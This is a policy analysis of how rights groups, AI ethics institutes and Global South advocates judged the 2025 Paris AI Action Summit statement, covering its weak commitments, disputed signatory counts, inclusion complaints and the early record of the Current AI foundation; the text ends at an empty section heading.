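# How AI ethics and civil society groups judged the 2025 Paris AI summit statement

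## What did the Paris statement say, and what did groups welcome in it?

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), or the Paris statement, is a non-binding declaration on AI governance. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission endorsed it on 11 February 2025, at the close of a two-day summit in Paris that France and India co-chaired. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Over the following weeks, digital rights groups, AI ethics institutes and advocates from the Global South (Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) published responses. Most were disappointed, but a fair number welcomed parts of it, usually the range of subjects and people involved rather than any particular promise.

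The summit was the third in a series. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and South Korea held the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 (dates from *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS). Both meetings concentrated on AI's risks. France widened the programme to five work streams, which Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists: AI in public services, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and the governance of AI across borders. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland follows in Geneva in 2027. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that no secretariat or standing rules connect the meetings and that nobody tracks whether the promises of one survive to the next, which leaves each host more or less free to start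 again.

### The text and its verbs

The statement is short: 799 words, by the count in Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. The signatories set themselves six priorities. They want to:

- make AI accessible, so as to reduce digital divides
- ensure that it is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- help innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
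- steer AI towards good effects on work and labour markets
- make it sustainable "for people and the planet"
- strengthen international cooperation on governance

None of the six priorities comes with a figure, a date or a responsible body. The drafting is also hasty in places. Read literally, the English phrase "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development" could mean that concentration drives the recovery. The French translation adds a comma and a "thus", which rules out that reading.

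Three measures are supposed to deliver these priorities. The first is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which became the foundation Current AI, to support digital public goods (software, data and models open to all) and help countries with computing power, auditing, talent and finance. The second concerns AI's energy use, which governments discussed for the first time at one of these summits. They welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. The third is a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, training and working conditions.

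The statement mentions human rights in two places. The signatories declare that the summit's approach "will enable AI to be human rights based", and later list human rights law among the subjects for "a global reflection", along with safety, innovation, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. The list also includes humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which is odd because a footnote limits the whole statement to civil uses of AI. The signatories also reaffirm commitments to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted in its Global Digital Compact. A three-sentence paragraph near the end covers safety.

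How much any of this asks of a signatory depends on the verb.

| Subject | Verb in the English text | What it asks of a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI platform | founding members "have launched" | Action, but only from nine countries |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" | To keep a promise made earlier at the UN |
| Information integrity, transparency | "will keep addressing", "continue the work" | To carry on |
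| AI and energy | "have discussed", "welcoming" | Nothing further |
| AI and jobs | "recognize the need" | Better shared knowledge, with no deadline |
| Human rights, equality, consumers | "underline the need for a global reflection" | More discussion |
| Other governance forums | "take notes of" | Nothing |
| Earlier safety commitments | "note" | Nothing |

The statement plainly says "launched" only once, and that commitment binds Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. The other 49 countries that signed have no part in it unless they choose to join. The promise about the observatory is slightly firmer in French than in English. The AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), which the French presidency marked as a translation from English, says the energy discussion led governments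 to "create" the observatory, while the English text has them "welcoming" it.

One sentence of the statement became weaker in the last days before the summit. In the near-final version that EU delegations received on 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the governments claimed to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they take note of what other forums are doing. The two versions otherwise differ only in two footnotes and the number of countries attending.

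Nobody disputes that the statement is non-binding. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) classifies it as a non-binding instrument ("NBI") and records that all member states voted to endorse it on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Italy voted yes but attached a reservation saying it would decide later whether to join the public-interest platform, because "there are not enough details about it available to date". The platform was the statement's firmest measure, and advocacy groups soon made the same complaint about the whole statement.

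### Who signed

The version of the statement on the Prime Minister of Canada's website lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French government's French version has the same list. The countries include China, India, Japan, all 27 EU member states, seven African states and four Latin American states (Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay).

Other counts have circulated, and most are easy to explain. The French presidency's English release, evidently an earlier one, lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57 countries. *The Paris AI Summit*, a post by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green for Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, also gives the figure of 57, presumably taken from that release. The release also names 15 organisations as signatories, including the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face, the European consumer federation BEUC and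 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington. A few organisations that speak for the public were therefore listed as signatories at first. The later list includes only governments and the two blocs, with no explanation of the change.

New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) gives the number of signatories as 60, which is the total if both blocs are counted as countries. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61, which is harder to explain. VOV World, the Vietnamese broadcaster, also reports 61 and attributes the figure to the French presidency. BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration* reported 58 and added that more countries might join later. One late signature on top of the 60 names would explain 61, and two would explain the 62 in some later accounts, but neither official list identifies any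 late signatories.

TEDIC's *AI Action Summit* gives signatories that do not match Canada's list. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation whose director attended the summit, names Colombia and Peru among the first signatories and says that Argentina, Barbados, Guatemala, Haiti, Jamaica and Panama signed the following day. None of the eight is on Canada's list. All but Panama and Peru are listed as supporters of a different initiative, on the page of the 4P Secretariat's *Paris pact for people and the planet*. That pact came out of a 2023 summit on development finance and climate. The Paris statement refers to the pact in its opening paragraph and borrows part of its name, so TEDIC most likely confused the two. Panama may have joined the pact after the secretariat drew up that version of its list, but Peru is on neither list. The error matters because TEDIC argues that Latin America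 was largely absent from the summit, and the official list has even fewer countries from the region than TEDIC supposed.

### Why some advocates saw progress

The welcome stemmed partly from complaints about the earlier summits. After Seoul, civil society groups (organisations that are neither government nor business) told Computer Weekly that narrow corporate interests dominated the field of AI safety. They asked for mandatory commitments from companies, tests of how systems behave among real people and institutions, and a say for workers and others affected by AI. A summit about jobs, energy and the public interest seemed closer to what they had asked for.

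Tasioulas and colleagues praised the statement most directly, calling it a "welcome shift" from a rhetoric of safety centred on existential threats, above all at Bletchley Park, towards shared concerns about sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. They agreed with the American vice-president, JD Vance, that large companies that call for safety rules may gain from them, since the rules can keep out smaller competitors, but they doubted that Washington would act on this. They also argued that AI which serves workers needs antitrust action and strong unions, and that regulation for those ends should not be framed as safety. They therefore welcomed the priority the statement gives to market concentration, as well as the room it leaves for countries to regulate differently.

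Still, they titled the post a missed opportunity, and in places they credit the signatories with more than the statement contains. They write that it emphasizes environmental responsibility in balancing the trade-offs between AI and its energy use, but the statement doesn't mention trade-offs. It describes governments sharing knowledge, promoting discussion and showcasing "energy-friendly AI innovation".

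Other groups praised the gathering more than the document. Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* reports a "welcome diversity of civil society voices" on panels and in workshops, and a tone that many fellow organisations found markedly different from that in Britain or South Korea. Creative Commons, which maintains the best-known licences for sharing creative work, was an official participant and spoke on a panel. It acknowledged that groups like itself do not "hold the pen" when governments draft declarations, and it found the political statements about the public interest repetitive and vague. Digital Journal's *How to build AI as a force for social good* (2025) summarises a similar assessment by Nabiha Syed, executive director at Mozilla, that this summit was more inclusive than its predecessors but that civil society needs a role in decisions as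 well as an invitation to attend.

Mozilla's chairwoman, Mitchell Baker, was warmer, calling the summit "one of the most positive and proactive international gatherings on AI so far" in *Paris AI Action Summit*. Her main reason was that governments treated open-source AI as an asset in Paris, after treating it as a risk at Bletchley. The statement partly supports her view, since the signatories say that their solutions focus on "open AI models". But Baker also sat on the summit's steering committee, and Mozilla's business is open-source software. A year later, Hickok and colleagues, who were outside the organising team, judged that the steering committee and working groups had had "variable impact" and that access to the main summit was restricted.

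Some people who liked little else about the summit welcomed its attention to energy. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the energy observatory's results were something to look forward to. Müller and Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they were mostly critical of the summit but were glad that the sustainability of AI itself had reached international politics.

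Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, gave the only thorough defence of the text itself, in a commentary published on eTrade for all. It argues that the text was deliberately modest, and that France called it a "statement" where earlier hosts had issued declarations and used it to move the debate from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, consumer protection and monopolies. Diplo also commends the text's three references to multistakeholder processes (in which civil society, companies and researchers take part alongside governments) and its support for the UN when the UN was under attack.

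This reading is useful because it doesn't treat every soft verb as a failure, and a text that China, India and the EU can all sign will have soft verbs. Some of Diplo's evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Diplo sees AI sovereignty in the line that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", and stresses the unusually firm "must". That line comes from the 2023 pact, whose second principle, on the 4P Secretariat's page, is about each country's own route to the climate targets of the Paris Agreement. Diplo also finds a "strong call" against market concentration, but this is half a clause, the one with the missing comma.

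### Whether breadth pushed safety out

Diplo counts the retreat from safety as an achievement, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects people and society, objected to it. On 10 February, before the formal unveiling, the institute called the declaration "not strong enough", UKTN reported in *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute*. Its director, Gaia Marcus, then told Computer Weekly that the statement "fails to build on the mission of making AI safe and trustworthy" and on the safety commitments of previous summits. She added that it contains "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable for harms", and that the gap between public expectations on safety and government action is growing.

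The Australian government took the opposite view. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, the text builds on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. In the sentence at issue, the signatories commend the two earlier summits as "essential" to cooperation on safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Diplo's commentary, which is friendly to the text, explains that in diplomatic usage "noted" falls just short of ignoring. Those commitments had some substance, since large AI firms had agreed at Bletchley and Seoul to have a network of public safety institutes test their systems. The Paris signatories did not revoke the commitments, but they did not extend them or ask the companies about their progress either, so Marcus's view is better supported.

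On accountability, the statement contains no complaint procedure, liability rule, audit duty or reporting duty for companies. The word "audit" appears once, among the things the public-interest platform will support. Immediately after the summit, the EU, a signatory, dropped its planned AI liability directive, which would have helped people seek redress when AI systems infringe their rights.

Marcus's complaint is about who answers for products that companies already sell. Campaigners on catastrophic risk were angry that the statement left out future systems that could escape human control. In Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called this omission "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Oxford authors would welcome much of what Russell deplores. They have less reason to disagree with Marcus, who told Computer Weekly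 that AI needs shared standards and testing infrastructure like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Marcus did not object to the wider agenda either. The institute saw promise in both initiatives launched alongside the statement, the public-interest foundation and the Coalition for Sustainable AI, provided the foundation finds enough support and stays independent.

Safety clearly lost prominence in Paris. Knott notes in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the signatories do not mention the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned and whose first full edition came out shortly before the Paris meeting. European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* also finds "no substantial commitments to AI safety". It is much less clear that the broader agenda was the cause. If jobs, rights and the environment had crowded safety out, one would expect firm commitments on them,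 but the wording there is as weak as it is on safety. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wanted the broader agenda, yet he told Davies that the communiqué "doesn't adequately speak to the sort of real-world risks and harms" that researchers had documented. He meant the harms of systems already in use and the unequal access to computing power that keeps smaller countries out.

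## Why did rights groups and Global South advocates call its promises vague?

Most rights groups went to Paris wanting AI regulated by law. On 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, Amnesty International's *Global/France* (2025) called in its headline for "binding and enforceable regulation". Damini Satija, who directs Amnesty's work on technology and human rights, wanted rules that apply from the research stage onwards, with no exemptions for police, border agencies or national security bodies. She argued that people harmed by an AI system should be able to seek redress, and that to do so they first need a right to know when AI influenced a decision about them and how the system works.

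Five days earlier, well over 100 organisations had signed *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system of exploitation* (2025), a joint statement in Le Monde. Most were European, but they included Conectas from Brazil, the Media Alliance of Zimbabwe, the Bangladesh Internet Governance Forum and the Taiwan Association for Human Rights. The signatories called future existential risk a distraction from existing harms, such as the profiling of people on benefits in France, Denmark and the Netherlands. They also criticised the AI supply chain, citing cobalt mining for batteries and Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid less than two dollars an hour to label toxic content. They found even the EU's AI Act inadequate because it is weak on surveillance and predictive policing and does not apply outside the EU, while European companies profit from exporting surveillance tools. They wanted binding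 frameworks and the freedom for people to reject AI that does not fit their idea of society.

The Paris statement hardly addresses any of this. It mentions working conditions once, as something AI might improve, and does not mention the people who label the data. It covers only civil uses of AI, which excludes the autonomous weapons that Amnesty also raised. It does not mention policing or border control, though both are civil uses.

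### Rights without details

After the summit, ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, described the statement's language on human rights as "weak and generic" in *AI Summit* (2025). The wording supports this criticism. The words "privacy", "discrimination", "surveillance" and "remedy" do not appear, and apart from gender equality, the only specific right the signatories name is intellectual property. ARTICLE 19 also contrasted the statement's tone with that of the 2023 Bletchley declaration, whose signatories warned of "significant risks" and the urgency of addressing them. The Paris statement uses the word "risks" once, in connection with information integrity.

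ARTICLE 19 also objected to the summit's emphasis on private companies. It thought the summit neglected some of the gravest dangers, which arise when public bodies use AI in welfare, migration and law enforcement. One of the five work streams dealt with public services, but the statement did not reflect any of that concern.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, was more generous about the motives. It thought the statement had "the right intentions" but no tangible action, and blamed geopolitics for that. Its most useful criticism compared the statement with resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted in the previous 18 months. According to Access Now, these apply human rights law to the whole life of an AI system and prohibit systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Such resolutions are recommendations, so "prohibit"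 is too strong, but recommending against a class of systems is still much more definite than the "global reflection" that the Paris signatories called for. The signatories acknowledged the UN resolutions in a long list of other initiatives, but left out the passage on systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders welcomed the statement's reference to information integrity, which the 2024 Seoul declaration had left out, but complained that no concrete measures followed. The statement commits governments to "keep addressing" the risks, without saying how. The organisation wanted far more specific measures: liability for developers whose products damage the public's right to reliable information, consent and payment when they use journalists' work, and criminal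 penalties for deepfakes made to manipulate people. It also wanted AI systems that provide news to link to their sources, and thought that systems that fail to meet such standards should not be on the market for that use.

Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, who liked the energy observatory, told Davies that "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing unless the signatories share an understanding of them, which she doubted. The text supports her criticism, because the signatories define neither word and apply each to several things. "Inclusive" describes something different in each of three paragraphs: the summit's approach, AI itself, and dialogue between governments and others. "Sustainable" applies to AI, hardware and economic growth. Galissaire also said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more", and in the sentence about human rights law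 they do commit only to further discussion.

### Can sixty governments do better?

One reply to this criticism is that a text some 60 governments have to agree on can do little more than set a direction. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, took roughly this view, describing the statement as a landmark that "sets a foundation" for later policy. ITU was itself involved in the summit. Its secretary-general moderated the closing discussions, and the statement names its AI for Good conference as one of the next milestones. But Galissaire, who knows the diplomatic side, gave the same explanation for the statement's weakness. She said that when that many countries draft together, they look for the smallest common denominator, though she thought little of the result.

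The reply is a fair answer to anyone who expected a two-day summit to produce enforceable law, but Amnesty had asked for progress towards such law, which was possible in a non-binding text. The Council of Europe already had a treaty on AI and human rights. The Paris signatories acknowledge the Council's "works" but do not name the treaty or encourage anyone to join it. China might have refused to sign a text that did either.

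The number of governments involved poorly explains the rest of the vagueness. The UN General Assembly has 193 members, yet Access Now could cite its firmer language as the existing consensus. Politics had changed by February 2025, which may have made governments unwilling to repeat that language. They could also have defined "inclusive" or set a date for reporting back without a treaty. The signatories list four coming meetings at which to "follow up on our commitments", but no government has to report anything at them.

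Amnesty remained critical after the summit. In an article for The Wire, an Indian news site, its senior director of research and policy called the summit a major lost opportunity and noted that Emmanuel Macron's opening speech never acknowledged harm to human rights. The article ends by repeating Amnesty's pre-summit demand for "enforceable and binding AI regulations".

### Who got into the room

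Complaints about inclusion are harder to judge because groups used the word variously to mean who was invited, who had a say in the text, and what poorer countries would gain. A summit can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The rights groups largely agree that it was hard for civil society to attend the summit. Satija said that organisers had failed to support advocates who needed visas to enter France, a particular obstacle for people from the Global Majority (a name that many groups prefer to Global South). Access Now and some of its partners, particularly those in the EU, attended the main summit, but Access Now regretted that so few other civil society organisations got an invitation. Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that tickets were extremely difficult for such organisations to get. He added that governments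 did not deal directly with anyone else on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second.

TEDIC thought the few Latin American governments that attended, including Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica, had little influence on the agenda. It quotes Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, which observed that most representatives came from Europe and North America and that private companies and academics from those regions dominated the discussion. In its view, Latin America needs a common agenda of governments, civil society and universities, or it risks becoming a testing ground for other people's AI. Neither group gives a headcount, so it is hard to tell how uneven the attendance was.

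Africa was more visible. TEDIC noted the African Union's presence, and Dalberg's *The AI Action Summit 2025* describes an "Africa AI Village" where start-ups and innovation hubs showed their work. Dalberg, a consultancy, writes mostly about business and philanthropy, but it also reports that African academics and civil society organisations were actively engaged. *India seeks inclusive AI for Global South* (Jacob, 2025) reports that India, the co-chair, belonged to all five preparatory working groups. So the charge that the Global South was absent fits Latin America and non-governmental groups much better than it fits governments.

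Much of the civil society programme took place outside the main venue. Renaissance Numérique (2025) counted at least 70 side events on 11 February. At its own event, nearly 100 experts drew up a wish list for AI governance, and Zakariyau Yusuf of the Tech Governance Project spoke about the role of African civil society. Governments had already agreed the text of the summit statement, and they published it that same day.

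### Who wrote the text

Komaitis described the statement as the product of "government-only input". TEDIC likewise said that nobody had consulted civil society or academics about the document beforehand. France had backed a consultation of more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, which its organisers called the most extensive before any AI summit, but it was about what the summit should try to do and ended months before governments settled the statement's wording.

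The public half ran online from 16 September to 4 November 2024. According to *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), the report on the results, 11,661 people took part, submitting 575 proposals and casting 121,325 votes for, against or neutral. Analysts grouped the 502 valid proposals into ideas. A proposal counted towards consensus if more than 60% of votes favoured it, and as controversial if support was below 60% and opposition above 15%. After removing borderline cases, they had 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

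Participants supported stronger legal frameworks, labels on AI-generated content, and limiting AI to particular uses and sectors, which would have pleased Amnesty. They disagreed about banning AI altogether and about using it to simplify administrative procedures, the idea that attracted the most proposals (56). The exercise is weak evidence of opinion in the Global South, because the analysts compared the participants with figures for the French population and several of the popular proposals refer to European rules.

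The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, ran the expert half of the consultation. It collected advice from more than 200 people in universities, charities, unions and scientific bodies on five continents. The full consultation produced five priorities for the summit, and the statement touches on each.

| Priority | What participants proposed | Nearest thing in the Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
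| Global governance | Scientific cooperation on AI risks; ways for civil society and the Global South to take part | The UN panel and dialogue, both promised earlier |
| Safety standards | A report card on companies' commitments; thresholds for oversight | A sentence noting the voluntary commitments |
| Education and work | A global education initiative; a task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories on jobs |
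| Environment | Mandatory efficiency standards; a public ranking of AI systems | An observatory on energy use |
| Public-interest uses | AI for health, climate and fighting disinformation | The public-interest AI platform |

The statement left out nearly everything that would check or bind a company. The clearest example is a report card on whether companies had kept their earlier promises. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* explains that companies had made numerous promises at earlier summits, but no mechanism existed to check whether they kept them. OpenMined, which develops privacy-preserving ways to audit AI, had suggested how to verify the promises without exposing confidential information. A report card would not have required a new law or new promises from companies.

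Before the summit, more than 40 organisations complained in a letter, which appears in Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*, that governments usually hear civil society only after taking their decisions, "in a performative and tick-the-box manner". The summit's organisers did better on timing, since they planned to pass the public's answers to the working groups. But the statement does not mention the consultation, and its signatories give no reasons for leaving out the report card or anything else, so the effect for participants was much the same as if they had been heard after the decisions were taken.

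### What the Global South was promised

TEDIC thought the statement showed no real commitment to the Global South. That is a little harsh on a plain reading of the text. The signatories stress "the need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacities, and they call nothing else urgent. Five of the nine founding members of the public-interest platform are in the Global South. But this priority, like the others, lacks figures and responsible bodies, so TEDIC was right to call the measures vague and unenforceable.

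Two members of the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces an index of how countries handle responsible AI, gave New America rather different assessments of the summit. Nicolás Grossman mainly concluded that it had missed the chance to address the deep inequalities that AI contributes to. Countries in the Global South have to use AI for urgent problems at home while competing with a few very powerful states and companies, and he didn't see how they could do both without international cooperation. He acknowledged that several important side events had focused on ethics and human rights.

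Faisal Lalani credited the organisers with bringing the Majority World, his term for the Global South, "at the table", and was pleasantly surprised that so few countries had refused to sign. But he said future declarations should address specific Majority World problems and contain more commitments that Majority World countries initiate. In the long run, he said, those countries should have proportional representation in global governance. Lalani was mainly talking about states, while Derechos Digitales was also concerned with who dominates the discussion, which is why their views sound at odds. The statement gives little of the detail he wanted, since it refers to "developing countries" once and to linguistic diversity once, and otherwise describes no problem specific to the Majority World.

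African groups have tended to judge the series of summits more than the Paris text. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) argues that Global North actors long chaired the summits, which overlooks India's role in Paris. The think tank asked a more searching question about what it meant for governance led by the Global South that 88 countries signed the final declaration in New Delhi.

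Before the New Delhi summit, Amnesty raised concerns in an article in The Wire, citing facial recognition in Hyderabad and an automated system in Telangana that denied welfare to eligible people. When the summit took place, Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) called the engagement of civil society and affected communities "woefully absent from the start". Holding the summit in the Global South had therefore not resolved local rights campaigners' concerns. Hickok and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the whole summit series and called for civil society, especially Global Majority groups, to help set agendas and make decisions.

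### The same requests at the UN

The Paris signatories had reaffirmed a promise to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the UN, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Third World Network's account of the preparations. Many of the groups that had criticised the Paris summit, or their allies, told the UN beforehand what they wanted from the dialogue.

In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a May 2026 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of Global South groups, declared that voluntary safety commitments had failed and asked for binding standards of public accountability. Several of its procedural requests seem to respond to the Paris summit. It wanted travel money for underrepresented communities, at least half of the speaking time for people outside government, and a civil society representative to help draft the summary. It also wanted the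 summary to record disagreements so that minority views would not disappear. Some of the forum's language is less exact and would have fitted into the Paris statement, such as its hope that governments would affirm "the capability to expand life choices for all".

Access Now, ARTICLE 19, Derechos Digitales and Research ICT Africa joined 21 other organisations in a separate submission that month. According to Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026), the groups asked for a targeted agenda grounded in international human rights law, and for civil society to have a role in the outcomes as well as the meetings.

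The forum went further in July, in a joint statement with the Global South Alliance. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* puts the forum's membership at 45 organisations and the alliance's at 26, the latter from Africa, Asia and Latin America. CIPESA (2026), a policy group for eastern and southern Africa, published the statement as a member of the alliance. In it, the two coalitions denied that the present AI order has any legitimacy. They complained that "international consensus declarations" consistently underplay AI's harms, and that the many summits had failed to tackle the concentration of power in a few American and Chinese companies. They proposed a global moratorium on selling and using high-risk systems, naming remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They also wanted a publicly funded computing facility,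 a "CERN for AI", open to researchers from developing countries.

After the meeting, five coalitions jointly assessed it in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They thanked the co-chairs and called the dialogue a welcome beginning. They also found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly to each other. For the second dialogue, they again requested binding standards, and help with visas for people from the Global South.

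## Did Current AI and the sustainability coalition turn the words into action?

The public-interest platform, Current AI, was the only measure in the Paris statement with substantial funding. By the summer of 2026 it had a chief executive, an experimental chatbot and its first four grantees. Most groups that commented on the idea liked it. The most fundamental objection was that more AI, however well meant, is the wrong thing to fund, and spending the money faster would not address that. Groups responded much less favorably to the Coalition for Sustainable AI from the start.

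### From platform to foundation

The Paris signatories described a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" without naming an organisation. Current AI launched the same day, but its launch release, the MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), does not use that phrase. Still, eight of the platform's nine founding countries are among Current AI's nine country partners. India is only on the statement's list, and Switzerland is only on Current AI's. India's absence from Current AI is odd, given that it co-chaired the summit.

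Current AI had seven core partners at launch: the French government, Google, the software company Salesforce, the MacArthur, Ford and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and AI Collaborative, a philanthropic initiative. Together with other governments and donors, they committed 400 million dollars, of which France's share was 100 million euros. The foundation set itself three aims:

- data: wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in areas such as media, healthcare and education
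- openness: open standards and tools that other people can adapt
- accountability: ways to audit AI systems and measure their social and environmental effects

These aims cover much of what the statement promised, but not computing power. Emmanuel Macron did mention computing power in the release. He also said that Current AI would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe", an industrial goal that conflicts a little with serving a global public interest.

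The public's role under the third aim is also unclear. The launch release refers to "public engagement", which could mean a survey. An almost identical sentence in the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* instead refers to "public oversight", which would give people some power over AI systems.

### The first eighteen months

Current AI was slow to start. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was still looking for its first chief executive in July (Current AI, 2025). The job went to Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla and earlier founded the educational electronics company littleBits. Bdeir describes the goal as a public option for AI, free to anyone, like the World Wide Web.

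Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, 16 months after its launch. It gave 3.2 million dollars to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026). The organisations are building datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and tools for auditing AI systems. Bdeir admits that none of the four has fully worked out who owns the data.

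Current AI has also helped to make two products. One is Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Its design is open source, so others can build on it. Current AI developed the device with the Indian government's language unit, although India is not on the list of partners.

The second product, Alpha Chat, is an experimental chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Mozilla, Hugging Face and MIT Media Lab, assembled it in seven weeks from open-source parts. It runs on Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that the chatbot does not present itself as a person or try to keep users talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent and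 which tools it is using, and lets them delete all their data with one click.

Alpha Chat is the first milestone in a 12-month project called AI Potluck. The project has since released a version 0.2, announced in *Make AI Yours*. Its slogan, in AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public*, overstates what open source provides. Anyone can reuse the components, but Current AI and its partners run the chatbot, and the public has no vote on what they do with it.

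### Enough money, and enough independence?

Access Now welcomed Current AI, as did Müller and Spielkamp, who were encouraged that at least some of the money at the summit was going to an organization that wanted AI to serve society. Like everyone in February 2025, they were judging its stated purpose. It is easier now to check whether Current AI meets the Ada Lovelace Institute's conditions of enough support and real independence.

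Current AI's fundraising has gone poorly so far. It wants to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years, an average of $500 million a year. It started with commitments of $400 million and reported "over $400 million" in July 2025. A year later, The Next Web still put the total at more than $400 million. These are commitments, so the cash in hand may be lower. "Mobilise" is also a flexible word, since funders often use it to include money that other people spend alongside them.

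The first grants come to less than one per cent of the commitments, which is a small beginning, though the foundation also spends money on the chatbot, the device and staff. Bdeir rejects the comparison, saying that scale is "the Big Tech paradigm". That is a good answer for the Amazon project, where a small tool that a community controls may be what is needed. It is less convincing for the foundation's larger ambition, a complete set of open technology from chips to apps, because that is expensive at any size and because Current AI chose the 2.5 billion target itself.

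Current AI's independence is harder to judge. Two of its backers, Google and Salesforce, sell AI. The 11 people who signed an open letter supporting its launch were all from industry, including the heads of Mistral and Hugging Face and a member of OpenAI's board. Bdeir replies that the backers are funders, not investors, and get no financial return. But funders can still influence an organisation, most obviously by making it reluctant to criticise them.

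Current AI's choice of model for its chatbot counts in the foundation's favour. Google and Mistral both publish models that anyone can download, but Current AI used Apertus instead. It chose Apertus after what EPFL, one of the model's makers, calls an independent evaluation of openness, governance, language coverage and the origins of the training data. A more demanding test would be for one of the auditors Current AI funds to examine a Google product and publish the results.

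All four of the first grant recipients are in the Global South. The region is less well represented among the funders, with four of the nine country partners (Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria) and none of the seven core partners. Current AI has also agreed to build open technology with Sakana AI, a Japanese company that supported the launch, for the Japanese language and for Global South communities that the big models serve poorly. It is not yet clear how much of that work will go to each.

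Creative Commons raised a different concern about money, arguing that philanthropy cannot replace public investment. Alpha Chat is a good example. Public institutions in Switzerland had already built its most expensive component, the language model. Current AI chose the model and brought together the people who could turn it into a product. That is useful work for a foundation, but it depends on governments having already paid for a model worth using.

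### Can a public option compete?

The white paper *Public AI* (2024) makes the usual case for this kind of investment. It argues that today's AI systems rest on decades of public research and on text that countless people wrote, but that a handful of unaccountable companies control them. It proposes building AI as public infrastructure.

Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, accepted much of this. They attended the summit as delegates and said they strongly supported the French effort to create an open, decentralised public-interest AI ecosystem. But they feared it would fail without an equally strong commitment to exposing how the market favours a few technology giants. Those companies control the infrastructure and the routes to customers, so they are best placed to capture the value that others create. A large company may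 therefore profit from a public model by running it on its servers or distributing it through its app store.

Current AI's record does not refute this. Even Apertus, one of the most public language models, was trained on Nvidia chips. Suno Sutra avoids part of the problem because it works offline, without a cloud service, but a pocket device is a limited substitute for the AI most people use. Commercial developers also give models away to win market share, which makes it hard for a charity to compete on price.

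A foundation cannot break up a company or force it to open its services to competitors, so AI Now's argument is really about governments. In Paris, governments addressed market concentration in only half a clause. Current AI could fund research into the subject, but that would be uncomfortable because Google is one of its core partners.

### Birhane's objection

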